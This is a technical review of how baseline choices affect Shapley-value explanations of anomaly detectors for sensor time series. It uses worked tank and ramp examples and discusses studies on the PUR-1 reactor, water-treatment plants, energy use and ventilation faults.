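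Suppose the anomaly score is the absolute forecast error, and the observed next value stays fixed as the target. The two players are the first pair of readings and the last pair, and the baseline is the sensor's training mean of 5.

| Pairs at observed values | Composite window | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 3.8 |
| first | 8.0, 8.2, 5, 5 | 5 | 3.8 |
| last | 5, 5, 8.4, 8.6 | 8.8 | 0 |
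| both | 8.0, 8.2, 8.4, 8.6 | 8.8 | 0 |

The first pair receives 0 and the last pair receives −3.8. The magnitude of the last pair's attribution is the distance from the baseline to the next value, so it grows as the ramp climbs. When the next value is 12, the last pair of an equally healthy ramp receives −7.

The table also shows that a jump does not always affect the score. Both middle rows contain one, but it falls just before the last two readings, which are the only ones this forecaster uses. If each reading is its own player, a jump can fall between those two readings and change the forecast. With only the third reading observed, the last two values are 8.4 and 5. The forecaster extends this drop to 1.6, and the score rises to 7.2, almost twice the score of a window with no genuine readings. With only the fourth reading observed, the last two values are 5 and 8.6, the forecast overshoots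 to 12.2, and the score is 3.4.

The third reading therefore raises the score by 3.4 if it switches before the fourth and lowers it by 3.4 if it switches after. Its Shapley value is zero, and the fourth reading again receives −3.8. The two artificial effects cancel here because the forecaster is linear and the numbers are symmetrical, but they need not cancel with a neural network.

Making the sensor's whole window a single player removes the jumps, but that player still receives −3.8. The choice of players determines which mismatches can occur. When each sensor's trace is a player, the traces in a composite are smooth but may be inconsistent with each other. Making each instant a player keeps the sensors consistent at any one instant, but the series can then jump from one instant to the next.

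The offset matters most when a real fault is small. If a fault changes the last reading from 8.6 to 9.0, the forecast becomes 9.6 and the score becomes 0.8, which is enough to trigger an alarm in a sensitive detector. The fault raises the faulty pair's attribution by 0.8, but the attribution is still negative, at −3.0.

Suppose the ramp is healthy again, and add a second sensor that normally stays at 5, with its own forecast and its own share of the score. Its last reading is a false 5.4, which makes its forecast wrong by 0.8. Against a baseline of 5, the second sensor correctly receives 0.8, while the healthy ramp receives −3.8. Analysts often rank inputs by the absolute size of their attributions, averaged over many records, as both *MoFed-Guard* and *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* do. For this alarm, ranking by absolute size would put the healthy ramp first.

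Treating the target as a player, as with the tank's forecasts, makes every attribution in the healthy window zero, because the baseline forecast of 5 is then compared with a baseline target of 5. This fixes the ramp example but does not help in general. Computing the tank's reconstruction error also replaces the input and target together, but a baseline of 5 still ranked the healthy sensor first.

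### Why more background records do not help

In the tank example, the attributions against a baseline of (m, m) were 9 − m for the healthy sensor and m − 7 for the faulty one. Both are linear in m, so their averages over a background set of normal records depend only on the average level in the set. Records from every level between empty and full, with a mean of 5, give 4 and −2, the same as the single baseline (5, 5). This also holds for any PCA detector that reconstructs the background records without error.

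Random sampling adds noise to this bias. If the levels have a standard deviation of sd and the set holds k independent records, the standard error of each attribution is

sd / √k

For a standard deviation of 3 metres and nine records, the standard error is 1.0. The errors in the two sensors' attributions are equal and opposite, because a sample with a higher level by chance lowers the healthy sensor's attribution by as much as it raises the faulty one's. With 900 records, the standard error falls to 0.1, and the explanation points to the wrong sensor more consistently.

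A small random set can do better by luck, but it ranks the faulty sensor first only if its mean level exceeds 8. If the levels follow a normal distribution, this happens about 16% of the time with a single record and about 0.1% of the time with nine. The weighted average of k-means centres equals the mean of the training data, so they give 4 and −2 with no sampling error.

A larger background set helps when sampling error is the only problem. Antwarg and colleagues tested their method on artificial records with four random features between 0 and 1 and two features that were sums, such as X₅ = X₁ + X₂. They built autoencoders by hand to match these sums exactly, then created 5,000 anomalies by giving one of the sums a random value. If X₅ was altered, a correct explanation had to include X₁, X₂ and X₅. Seven of the 5,000 explanations missed one feature. They traced these errors to the background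 set, and a larger set corrected all seven.

In a linear autoencoder of this kind, the Shapley value of an input is its weight times its distance from the background average. A feature close to that average can therefore drop out of an explanation, and a different background sample can bring it back. The artificial data had only one regime, so the average could not fall in the wrong one. The test also accepted the whole group of related features as the right answer, so it did not measure whether an explanation identified the false member, which depends on the baseline in the tank.

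### Which records go into the set

For the water-treatment plant, Franco de la Peña and colleagues drew a background set of 500 training windows, stratified so that 12.1% were anomalous, as in the full data. Stratifying keeps the share of anomalous windows from varying by chance. But they did not stratify by the plant's operating state, so a window recorded while a tank was filling could still take its missing readings from one recorded while the tank was draining.

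Because the background set includes attacks, the attributions explain why a window looks more suspicious than a typical mixture of normal operation and attacks. The detector is a classifier trained on labelled attacks, and its score is a probability between 0 and 1. If it scores normal windows near 0 and attacks near 1, the average score of the background set is about 0.12.

An operator using an error-based detector will usually want to compare an observation with normal operation alone. Attack records in the background can also hide the fault under study. Suppose that 88% of the background records for the tank are (9, 9), the ideal baseline, and 12% come from the same fault and read (9, 7). The observation is identical to those 12%, so every attribution against them is zero, and the faulty sensor's overall attribution falls from 2 to 1.76. The loss is small here but grows with the share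 of such records.

Franco de la Peña and colleagues also varied the size of the background set, from 10 to 320 windows, but only to measure memory use and running time. With 320 windows and 8,000 coalitions, KernelSHAP ran out of memory on their workstation. These tests do not show whether a larger set helps locate attacks more accurately, and the main experiment used 500 windows, which is outside the range they tested.

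### Stable attributions can be wrong

Kim and Park tested how much explanations change with the background set. They took one test sample from each of four data sets, redrew the background set ten times, and recomputed the attributions for each draw. Because their methods fill missing readings with the background mean, each new set slightly changes the replacement values. They compared the attribution maps by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

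They also ran a *deletion test*, in which they replaced the readings in a sample with background means, starting with those the explanation ranked highest, and measured how much the model's prediction worsened. A larger deletion score means that the model relies more on the readings the explanation ranked highest. The table shows both results. The methods use different players. KernelSHAP uses single readings, TimeSHAP uses time steps, and SequenceSHAP, WindowSHAP and TSHAP use stretches of time. GroupSegment-SHAP combines groups of variables with stretches of time.

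| Method | Similarity when the background changes | Human activity | Power transformer | Heart signals | S&P 500 (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | lowest | 0.523 | 10.344 | 0.066 | 1.18 |
| TimeSHAP | varies by data set | 2.294 | 14.867 | 0.098 | 2.41 |
| SequenceSHAP | varies by data set | 3.453 | 22.208 | 0.132 | 3.70 |
| WindowSHAP | consistently high | 1.912 | 17.344 | 0.087 | 1.62 |
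| TSHAP | consistently high | 3.089 | 24.411 | 0.087 | 3.24 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | highest | 3.955 | 26.524 | 0.171 | 5.94 |

GroupSegment-SHAP has the best stability and the best deletion score, but among the other methods, greater stability does not always come with a better deletion score. WindowSHAP was more stable than SequenceSHAP but had a lower deletion score on all four data sets. Part of KernelSHAP's instability may also come from the number of values it estimates rather than from the background. On the activity data, it has to estimate 1,152 separate values with the same number of model evaluations that GroupSegment-SHAP uses for about 36 players on average.

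High similarity is easy to reach when the background set is large. Kim and Park's settings allow up to 3,000 training samples, and the means of two sets that large barely differ. In the tank, even nine records are enough. Two background sets with mean levels of 4 and 6, one standard error either side of 5, give attributions of (5, −3) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The explanation that matches the true level is (0, 2), and its similarity to the average explanation of (4, −2) is −0.45. An engineer who redrew the background ten times would see ten nearly identical maps, and almost all of them would attribute the anomaly to the healthy sensor.

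Kim and Park also varied the replacement values. On the power-transformer data, GroupSegment-SHAP's deletion score was 28.9 with mean replacement, 27.7 with zeros and 27.5 with random noise. They conclude that the method does not depend on a particular choice. But individual explanations can change a lot even when the total score is similar. The deletion test also measures what the model relies on, which need not be the broken sensor. In the tank, for example, the detector relies on both sensors equally.

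The test of GroupSegment-SHAP on artificial data comes closer to checking correctness, because the source of each prediction was known. Each window had 100 time steps and 12 variables, and the target depended on one or two blocks, each a group of variables over a stretch of time. Methods were scored by the overlap between the true blocks and the readings they ranked highest. GroupSegment-SHAP's average overlap was 24.4% higher than that of the best competing method. However, it had an advantage because the true blocks had the same form as its players. None of the windows contained a sensor fault.

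## Baselines that move with time

A *moving baseline* changes with the system. It is an option when a baseline describes the wrong operating regime, which more records from the same training data cannot correct. The simplest type, a *held-start baseline*, takes the first reading in the detector's current window and holds it constant. An *expected-trajectory baseline* follows the course each signal should take during a known event. The two studies of Purdue University's PUR-1 reactor each tried one of these two types.

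### Holding the first reading

Dahm and colleagues chose a held-start baseline because the PUR-1 reactor spends most of its operating time at power levels far from its average, and an instant jump to average power would not be normal behavior. Their method is WindowSHAP with different values filled in for the missing stretches.

The detector reads eight signals: the neutron count, its rate of change, the positions of three control rods, and three signals that show whether each rod is moving. Control rods absorb neutrons, so moving them changes the reactor's power. The window's first reading replaces every missing reading of the neutron count and the rod positions, while zero replaces missing readings of the rate of change and the three movement signals.

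These choices are consistent with each other, because a constant neutron count has a rate of change of zero and a rod at a constant position is not moving. If the method had also held the rate of change at its first reading, the baseline for a window that began during a power rise would have combined a constant count with a positive rate, which is impossible. The complete baseline represents a reactor running steadily at its power from the start of the window.

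Dahm and colleagues collected 265,000 seconds of operating data between August 2022 and June 2023, and used 200,000 of them to train, tune and test the forecaster. They chose a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which carries a memory from one reading to the next, from four types of neural network. It takes 30 seconds of data as input and forecasts the neutron count five seconds ahead. Its typical error, with every signal scaled from 0 to 1, was 0.009 on normal test data and about 0.15 on records in which one or two signals falsely showed a shutdown. They report an attribution for each five-second stretch of each signal, which makes 48 attributions for eight signals over 30 seconds.

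The study's best-known figure, an accuracy of 93%, measures detection and does not involve Shapley values. Using averages of the forecast error over the last 5 and the last 60 seconds, the detector correctly labelled 93% of the seconds in the falsified records, which have between one and five false signals. It raised no false alarms in those records but missed about a fifth of the falsified seconds. Dahm and colleagues show examples and averages of the attributions but do not count how often the method picked out the right signals.

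They also used hand-written rules to find the false signals. One rule compares the reported rate of change with the rate calculated from the neutron count. When only the count was false, every flagged second broke this rule. When the rod positions were false too, 94% of flagged seconds broke a rule that compares each rod's position with its movement signal. The rules require an expert who knows the reactor, but unlike the Shapley values, they have a measured success rate in these two cases.

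### The healthy ramp again

A held-start baseline improves the explanation of the start-up ramp from the previous section. The window's readings were 8.0, 8.2, 8.4 and 8.6, followed by 8.8, and the last pair received −3.8 against the training mean of 5. The held-start baseline fills the gaps with the window's first reading instead, so the baseline window is 8.0 throughout, its forecast is 8.0 and its error is 0.8. Restoring the last pair removes that error, so the pair receives −0.8.

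The table gives the last pair's attribution in three situations. The expected trajectory in the last column is the ramp as it should have been.

| Situation | Training mean | Held start | Expected trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy ramp, next reading 8.8 | −3.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| healthy ramp, next reading 12 | −7.0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| last reading falsely 9.0 instead of 8.6 | −3.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

With the held-start baseline, the healthy pair's attribution no longer grows as the ramp climbs, because the baseline climbs from one window to the next. Within each window the baseline is flat while the ramp keeps rising, so the pair is still attributed the rise from the window's first reading to the reading the model forecasts. In the last row, this rise exactly cancels a real fault, and the faulty pair receives zero attribution even though the score is high enough to raise an alarm.

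The remainder is larger for steep ramps and long windows. In PUR-1, the forecast reading comes about 35 seconds after the first reading. The reactor's power grows by 0.1% to 5% per second in some transients, and at 1% per second it rises by about 40% in that time. A held-start baseline therefore suits a plant that is mostly steady and changes level occasionally. During a fast transient, healthy signals can still receive sizeable negative values because they help forecast the change.

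### Following an expected shutdown

During an emergency shutdown, signals change too fast for a flat baseline, but their course is predictable. When an operator presses the shutdown button at PUR-1, the control rods drop into the core and the power falls within seconds. Vasili and colleagues used this expected course as the baseline for all nine signals in their detector and advanced it second by second during the shutdown. The nine signals include the rods' positions and movements and three measures of the reactor's output: neutron count, power and neutron flux.

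Vasili and colleagues trained an autoencoder on full operating cycles, each lasting about an hour and a half from start-up to shutdown. They had 47 cycles and kept some back for tuning and testing. Emergency shutdowns were too rare and abrupt for the network to learn them well enough from these cycles, so the team trained it further on 20 recorded emergency shutdowns and used four more to check it.

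In each of the six test cases, one to six signals falsely showed steady operation during a shutdown. The three rod-movement signals were always genuine. Each second, the autoencoder reconstructed the latest ten seconds of data. If the error exceeded a threshold, the method computed Shapley values for stretches of each signal within that window and averaged them to get one value per signal per second.

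Vasili and colleagues do report how well the attributions worked. For each falsified signal, they measured the share of its false stretch that the method correctly marked as false:

| Falsified signal | Share correctly identified |
|---|---|
| neutron count | 95% |
| reactor power | 96% |
| neutron flux | 97% |
| each of the three control-rod positions | 99% |

These figures are closer to a measure of fault-finding than the 93% from the forecasting study. The method also found the right number of false signals in all six cases. Most mistakes came at the start and end of the false stretch. For roughly the first ten seconds, the false and expected readings were too similar to separate. After the signals returned to normal, the method kept marking them as false for about ten seconds, until the last false reading had left the window.

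The six cases are probably not independent tests. A signal's percentage is the same in every case in which it was false, which suggests that all six cases use one recorded shutdown. Vasili and colleagues also don't explain whether the expected course was an average of earlier shutdowns or the true readings from the shutdown under test. An operator would have access to an average but not to the true readings, and using the true readings would give the method the answer in advance.

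### Why the attributions have opposite signs

The falsified signals had negative Shapley values for the forecaster and positive ones for the autoencoder. The choice of target can reverse a sign, as the earlier tank example showed. In the reactor studies, the baselines reinforce this effect because one gives a high error and the other a low one.

| | Forecasting study (Dahm and colleagues) | Reconstruction study (Vasili and colleagues) |
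|---|---|---|
| True state of the reactor | steady power | emergency shutdown |
| State shown by the false signals | shutdown | steady power |
| Target | the false neutron count, kept fixed | the input itself, replaced along with it |
| Error when all inputs are at baseline | high | low |
| Effect of restoring a false signal | error falls | error rises |

In the forecasting study, when the window is filled with baseline values, the model forecasts steady power, which is far from the false neutron count. Replacing another false signal's baseline values with its recorded readings moves the forecast towards the false count, as sensor 2's false past reading did in the tank. Genuine signals receive Shapley values near zero because the reactor was steady and their readings hardly differed from the baseline.

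In the reconstruction study, a window filled with baseline values represents an ordinary shutdown, which the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct. Replacing a signal's baseline values with observed values that falsely show steady power creates a combination absent from the autoencoder's normal training data, so the reconstruction error rises.

Positive values are easier for an operator to use because the most suspicious signals come first. The detector in the reconstruction study also monitors all nine signals. Vasili and colleagues point out that the earlier forecaster depends on a single critical signal, which limits it when that signal is under attack. When several signals are false at once, however, each one's attribution shrinks because they share one error, so a fixed cut-off for calling a signal false could miss some of them.

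Both studies plot the global mean next to their own baseline, and the plots show how far the mean lies from the reactor's actual state. Neither study computes attributions with the global mean, so the case against it rests on an argument about reactor physics. Neither measures how many more false signals the moving baselines found.

### When a fault outlasts the window

A held-start baseline has a serious weakness because it comes from the sensors under investigation. If a fault lasts longer than the window, the first reading, and therefore the baseline, is faulty too.

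In the tank, sensor 1 correctly reads 9 metres and sensor 2 falsely reads 7. While the window starts before the fault, its first readings give a baseline of (9, 9), and sensor 2 correctly receives the whole score of 2. Once the window starts after the fault begins, the baseline becomes (9, 7). Every composite input then equals the observation, so both attributions are zero, even though the score is still 2 and the alarm continues.

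If the tank level is changing, the result is worse than an empty explanation. The current readings are (9, 7) in every row of the table.

| First readings in the window | Sensor 1 (healthy) | Sensor 2 (faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 9), before the fault | 0 | 2 |
| (9, 7), fault present, level steady | 0 | 0 |
| (8.5, 6.5), fault present, level rising | 1 | −1 |
| (9.5, 7.5), fault present, level falling | −1 | 1 |

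In the last two rows, the ranking depends on whether someone is filling or draining the tank, not on which sensor is broken.

Slow faults contaminate the baseline from the start. Suppose sensor 2 drifts so slowly that it already read 7.1 when the window opened. It then receives about 0.2 of the anomaly score of 2. The other 1.8 is part of the baseline score, which is not attributed to any sensor.

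When the anomaly score is a reconstruction error, scoring the baseline, as described earlier, reveals this problem. In the tank example, a clean baseline scores 0, while the contaminated ones score 2, the same as the alarm. This check is less useful when the score is a forecast error with a fixed target. In the forecasting study, the baseline error was high even when the window began with genuine readings, because the target was false.

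The PUR-1 results do not show how well a held-start baseline works during a long fault. Dahm and colleagues explained the windows with the largest forecast errors, which ended roughly five seconds after the false shutdown began. A 30-second window ending then starts about 25 seconds before the shutdown. The test of the expected-trajectory baseline was harder because the false readings lasted 100 seconds, ten times the length of the window. The attributions of the false output signals stayed positive almost until the false readings ended.

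One remedy is to freeze the baseline at the last readings before the alarm. This works as long as the frozen values remain a good estimate of the current state. In the tank example, with the baseline frozen at (9, 9), the faulty sensor ranks first until the level has risen by 1 metre, half the size of the fault. Beyond that, the healthy sensor ranks first.

An expected trajectory avoids contamination because it does not depend on the current readings, but someone must know which event is taking place. At PUR-1, the shutdown button identifies the event. Suppose instead that the reactor is running steadily and false signals show a shutdown, as in the forecasting study. If an engineer believed them and chose the shutdown trajectory as the baseline, the false signals would receive attributions near zero because they match it, and the anomaly score would be attributed to the genuine signals.

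### Forecasters that adapt to the fault

The contamination that affects baselines can also affect detectors. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) studied TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on a large, varied collection of time series. They applied it without further training to 11 days of data from 51 channels at a water-treatment plant. The last four days included anomalies. The model used 100 past values of each channel to forecast the next 32, and the anomaly score was the sum of the forecast errors over all channels.

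In the long anomaly that Uray and colleagues illustrate, the anomaly score jumped at the beginning and end but fell to almost zero in between. Once the forecaster's window lay entirely inside the anomaly, the model had only the abnormal pattern as context and forecast it accurately. Its F1 score was close to zero, while PCA reconstruction error scored 0.83 on the same benchmark. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of anomalies found, and is 1 for a perfect detector.) Uray and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two models define normal behaviour. PCA fits one fixed description to all the training data, so a long anomaly stays unusual, while the forecaster adjusts to whatever the last 100 readings contain.

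This result comes from one model on one benchmark, and it concerns only scores because the study computes no attributions. But the same mechanism removes the explanation in the tank example. Any method that defines normal from the recent past will treat a fault as normal if it lasts long enough. With a held-start baseline, the explanation disappears while the alarm continues, whereas with an adaptive forecaster the alarm stops too.

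The initial jump can still be useful. Uray and colleagues suggest that the channels with the sharpest jumps may point to the origin of a fault. An operator with a held-start baseline should therefore keep the explanation from the first moments of an alarm, since later ones may contain less information.

### Comparing the signals directly

An engineer who already knows the course each signal should follow may not need Shapley values, since subtracting that course from the readings seems enough to find the false ones. In the tank, the expected level is 9 metres and the two readings differ from it by 0 and 2 metres, so sensor 2 is the false one. With two sensors, the Shapley step cannot change the ranking, because the sensor farther from the baseline always receives the larger attribution. This objection applies with some force to the reconstruction study. Vasili and colleagues had scaled all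 their signals to a common range, so a direct comparison would have been easy to run, but they do not report one.

Adding a third sensor shows what the Shapley step can contribute. Suppose all three sensors should agree, and PCA reconstructs each reading as their average. The expected level is 9 metres, but the true level is 8. Sensors 1 and 2 correctly read 8, while sensor 3 reads 9.8.

| | Reading | Distance from expected 9 | Raw error | Shapley value |
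|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 (healthy) | 8 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.60 |
| Sensor 2 (healthy) | 8 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.60 |
| Sensor 3 (faulty) | 9.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

The direct comparison ranks the two healthy sensors first. The Shapley value ranks the faulty one first, because for a PCA detector it multiplies the distance from the baseline by the raw error. The two healthy sensors moved together, as the detector expects, which reduces their share. The raw error alone would have been enough in this case. For the stuck sensor at the start of the report, the raw error was misleading, but the distance from the baseline was right. Multiplying the two helps when one of them is misleading, but it can still fail. If sensor 3 falsely read 8.9, close to the mistaken expectation, its Shapley value would be slightly negative.

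Mayrhofer, Radojičić and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data*, put this question to a test. Their observations are whole curves, such as a year of temperatures in several places, and their baseline is the mean curve of each variable. The anomaly score is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation lies from the mean after allowing for the normal variation and correlation of the variables. For ordinary data with d variables, mean μ and inverse covariance matrix Ω, the Shapley value of variable k has a short formula:

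φₖ = (xₖ − μₖ) × Σⱼ Ωₖⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ)

As in the PCA formula, the first factor is the variable's own distance from the baseline. The second factor measures whether that distance is surprising, given the other variables. A corresponding formula holds for curves, so the method does not need to sample coalitions.

In the simulations, each observation consisted of ten curves. Mayrhofer and colleagues added a short wave-shaped disturbance to between one and nine of them and checked whether each method ranked the disturbed curves above the others. Shapley values did this more accurately than the plain distance from the mean curve, even though that distance used the true mean. Shapley values based on estimated means and covariances did almost as well as those based on the true ones.

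Finding the time of the disturbance was harder. The Shapley values generally beat the competing methods when each curve was divided into 5 or 10 intervals. With 100 intervals, they were no better than some of the alternatives and sometimes slightly worse. Mayrhofer and colleagues explain that neighbouring moments on a smooth curve are correlated, so part of the attribution spreads to the intervals on either side.

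The test supports the Shapley step when the variables are correlated and the score captures their correlation well. The simulated data followed the statistical model behind the score, so they suited it. An autoencoder's error may reflect the correlations between sensors less accurately, which could reduce the Shapley step's advantage over direct comparison.

### Mean curves

The mean curve is a moving baseline because its value changes with time, so the curves it is compared with must share a time axis. Mayrhofer and colleagues analysed 75 years of monthly sea-surface temperatures from four regions of the Pacific, with each year running from June to May. A warm December reading is therefore compared with a typical December rather than the annual average. For 2015–16, a year of strong El Niño warming, the largest contributions came from one central region, mainly between August and April.

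Past curves may contain faults, which would distort an ordinary average. Mayrhofer and colleagues therefore estimate the mean and covariance from the subset of curves that cluster most tightly. They tested this robust version on 115 recordings of electrical resistance during spot welding, 70 of which included a welding defect. Its AUC (the probability that the score ranks a defective weld above a sound one) was 0.95, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary version. This improvement is in detection, and it comes from the better covariance as well as the better mean.

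Robust estimation protects the baseline from faults in the archive, and computing the curve beforehand keeps out faults in the current record. However, a continuously running plant has no recurring period like June for matching records. Its engineers would have to align the records by an event, as Vasili and colleagues did with the press of the shutdown button, or search for normal records that resemble the current one.

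### Bridging a gap with a straight line

A method for classifiers fills missing stretches from the readings around them. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, divide a series into segments that match typical patterns, such as the main spike of a heartbeat, and use the segments as players. They replace a missing segment with a straight line between its end readings. If the segment runs from time a to time b, the baseline at time t is

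Bₜ = xₐ + (t − a) / (b − a) × (x_b − xₐ)

Filling a segment with a line that joins its two edges avoids the jumps that a zero or a mean creates there. Huang and colleagues compared the line with zero-filling on heart recordings with known important regions. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when an explanation ranks all the important points first, was 0.72 with the line and 0.71 with zeros. Precision averaged along the curve improved more, from 0.77 with zeros to 0.84 with the line. Other parts of the method mattered far more. Without the training step that makes the patterns resemble real segments, the area fell to 0.24.

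Huang and colleagues' method explains classifiers and may transfer poorly to anomaly scores. Replacing a heartbeat with a flat line removes a classifier's evidence for a diagnosis, as intended. But a missing heartbeat is itself an anomaly, so the baseline could get a higher anomaly score than the observation.

A straight line suits the healthy ramp, where it reproduces the missing readings exactly. It also removes a brief false spike between two sound readings. But the end readings must be sound, and during a live alarm the newest reading is often the one in doubt. If the ramp's last reading is falsely 9.0, a line across the whole window runs from 8.0 to 9.0 and keeps the false value. The baseline then has an error of 0.53, so the explanation accounts for only 0.27 of the 0.8 score. A line therefore works better for examining a short fault afterwards, when there are sound readings on both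 sides of it.

### The reactor's digital twin

The explanation methods from both reactor studies are now part of a larger system. In *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe a digital twin, a set of models that runs alongside the reactor and updates itself from live measurements. The twin includes a SHAP module for locating abnormal signals, and the module's description cites both studies. They benchmark the twin's physics models and their fast approximations, but not the SHAP module.

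A twin could in principle supply an expected trajectory for any manoeuvre, including ones that have never been recorded. Over a full operating cycle, the PUR-1 twin's estimates of reactor power differed from the measured values by 9.2% on average. If the error had to stay below half the size of the fault, as it did for the tank, reactor faults below about 18% would be hard to attribute. The twin calculates its estimates from measured rod positions, power and pool temperature. A false rod position would therefore make the expected trajectory wrong too, unless the engineers checked it against an independent source.

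## Baselines taken from similar normal records

A *nearest-normal baseline* uses past normal records with sensor readings similar to the current ones. Engineers can search for these records when they have no calendar or shutdown button to align past data. The method doesn't need an expected trajectory or a label for the current operating regime. It still works when a fault lasts longer than the detector's window, because the replacement readings come from the past.

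The procedure has four steps:

1. Store records or windows from normal operation, for example those with low anomaly scores.
2. Choose a distance between records. Engineers usually scale the readings first, so that a sensor in millimetres does not outweigh one in metres.
3. Find the k stored records nearest to the observation.
4. Use those k records as the background set and compute Shapley values as usual.

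The normal records for the electric heater contain two (current, power) states, off at (0, 0) and on at (10, 100). When the power meter reads low, the observation is (10, 90) and the nearest record is (10, 100). Using that record as the baseline correctly attributes the whole score to the meter, whereas a background set with equal numbers of both states ranked the healthy current sensor first.

### Early versions

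Researchers used neighbouring records to explain outliers before they used Shapley values. Takeishi cites several methods that search for the features that best separate an outlier from the normal records around it.

Giurgiu and Schumann (2019), in *Additive Explanations for Anomalies Detected from Multivariate Temporal Data*, applied a related idea to KernelSHAP by choosing a separate background set for each anomaly. Their detector was an autoencoder, and they explained the reconstructed values of the signals that made up at least 85% of the error. They gave each record an *influence weight*, which is the change in the detector's loss on the anomaly if that record counted slightly more in training. The background set consisted of the records with the largest positive weights. Read literally, this rule selects records that would make the anomaly harder to reconstruct if they counted more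 in training, and these need not resemble the anomaly. The candidates also included other anomalies, because the method uses no labels.

In brain recordings of 178 segments each, the autoencoder reconstructed an average of 26 segments poorly for each seizure it detected. In one example, the explanation kept 11 of the 26 as contributing to the anomaly and dropped the other 15, which the autoencoder also reconstructed poorly in recordings without a seizure. A shorter list saves experts time, but Giurgiu and Schumann did not compare their background with a random one, so the effect of their background on accuracy is unknown.

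Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, explicitly contrast anomalies with normal records. They keep the training records that the detector rates as most normal, group them into clusters, and draw up to a fixed number from each cluster so that a common operating regime doesn't crowd out a rare one. In data from 36 ventilation units, this sample covered the normal states much better than a simple random sample more than twice its size. The baseline for an anomaly is the nearest record in the sample.

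Sipple and Youssef use Integrated Gradients instead of Shapley values. They argue that the nearest normal record is the simplest baseline because it requires the smallest change to the observation. They also prove that two baselines give almost the same attributions if the baselines are close together, equally far from the anomaly and equally normal. This result does not cover baselines from different regimes. In their example, an anomaly is equally far from two regimes, and the regime that supplies the baseline determines whether the first or the second input gets all the blame. They accept both attributions as valid, but a technician still has to decide which part to inspect.

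They tested the method on a ventilation unit with a failing temperature sensor and an aircraft with a failing fuel pump. Technicians had labeled the relevant measurements, and the error was the average absolute difference between these labels and the attributions.

| Method | Aircraft (16 measurements) | Ventilation unit (12 measurements) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, nearest normal record | 6.0% | 7.5% |
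| SHAP | 7.4% | 13.1% |
| LIME, which fits a simple model around the observation | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| no blame assigned to anything (calculated) | 6.25% | 8.3% |

The last row follows from the definition of the error, because the labels for each anomaly sum to one. By this measure, the best method is only slightly better than giving no explanation. The test also compares attribution methods, so it does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

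In a second test, the attributions picked out at least one measurement associated with the fault in 51 of 53 repaired ventilation units. This result looks stronger than the first, but such a measurement may be only a symptom of the fault. In one case, the hot-water supply to a unit failed, and 74% of the attribution first went to the heating valve, which had opened fully to compensate. Half an hour later, the attribution was split almost equally between the valve and the airflow. Sipple and Youssef therefore advise technicians to look at the earliest attributions.

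### How a fault distorts the search

The observation contains the false reading, so the fault affects which records are nearest. In the table, each store contains every normal state of its system, and the search uses straight-line distance on unscaled readings.

| Case | Observation | True state | Nearest record | Healthy sensor | Faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heater, power meter reads low | (10, 90) | (10, 100) | (10, 100) | 0 | 100 |
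| tank, sensor 2 reads low | (9, 7) | (9, 9) | (8, 8) | 1 | 1 |
| idle machine, sensor 1 stuck | (5, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| heater, power meter dead | (10, 0) | (10, 100) | (0, 0) | 10,000 | 0 |

The search works in the first row because the fault is small compared with the gap between the heater's two states. In the last row, the dead meter makes the heater look switched off, so the anomaly is attributed to the current sensor because it reads a current. Scaling each reading by its normal spread helps only a little, because the observation is then equally far from both states.

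The tank and the stuck sensor show a more general problem with PCA detectors. PCA reconstructs an observation as the nearest point that fits the pattern it has learned. If the store contains a record at that point, the nearest-normal baseline equals the reconstruction, and the Shapley formula for PCA reduces to

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

This is the sensor's squared raw error, so with this search the Shapley value loses the advantage it had over raw errors in Takeishi's experiment with cars.

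The choice of distance can also change which sensor receives more of the anomaly score. If sensor 1 of the tank counts twice as much as sensor 2 in the squared distance, the nearest normal record is at 8.33 metres, and sensor 2 receives 1.33 of the score of 2. If sensor 2 counts twice as much, sensor 1 receives 1.33. In both cases the sensor with less weight ranks first, regardless of which sensor is broken.

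### Consistent explanations of energy use

Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, weight the search by how much each input matters for forecasting. They trained ten types of neural network on data from a home, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office building. Each network forecasts energy use from the previous 48 hours of ten features, such as past consumption, weather and time of day, which makes 480 inputs. An hour is anomalous if its forecast error falls well outside the usual range. The background set for that hour is the 100 training windows with the highest weighted cosine similarity to its input window:

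S(c, a) = Σ wᵢcᵢaᵢ / ( √Σ wᵢcᵢ² × √Σ wᵢaᵢ² )

Here a is the input window for the anomalous hour, c is a candidate window, and wᵢ is the exponential of input i's importance in a separate random forest, so an input with zero importance has a weight of 1. The largest weight in the household data was 1.35, for a recent consumption reading, so the weighting changes the search only mildly.

Cosine similarity compares the proportions of two records and ignores their size. In the tank example, (1, 1) and (9, 9) are equally similar to (9, 7), so this measure could not distinguish a nearly empty tank from a full one. The method also searches all the training windows without removing anomalous ones.

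Noorchenarboo and Grolinger compared their background with a random one, using LIME and four versions of SHAP. Their background reduced variability in all 25 combinations of data set and method, by 4% to 80% and by 38% on average. Fifteen of the reductions were statistically significant.

However, the variability here is the standard deviation of an input's attribution across different anomalies. It does not measure how much the explanation of one anomaly changes when the calculation is repeated. Anomalies can have different causes, in which case their correct explanations should differ.

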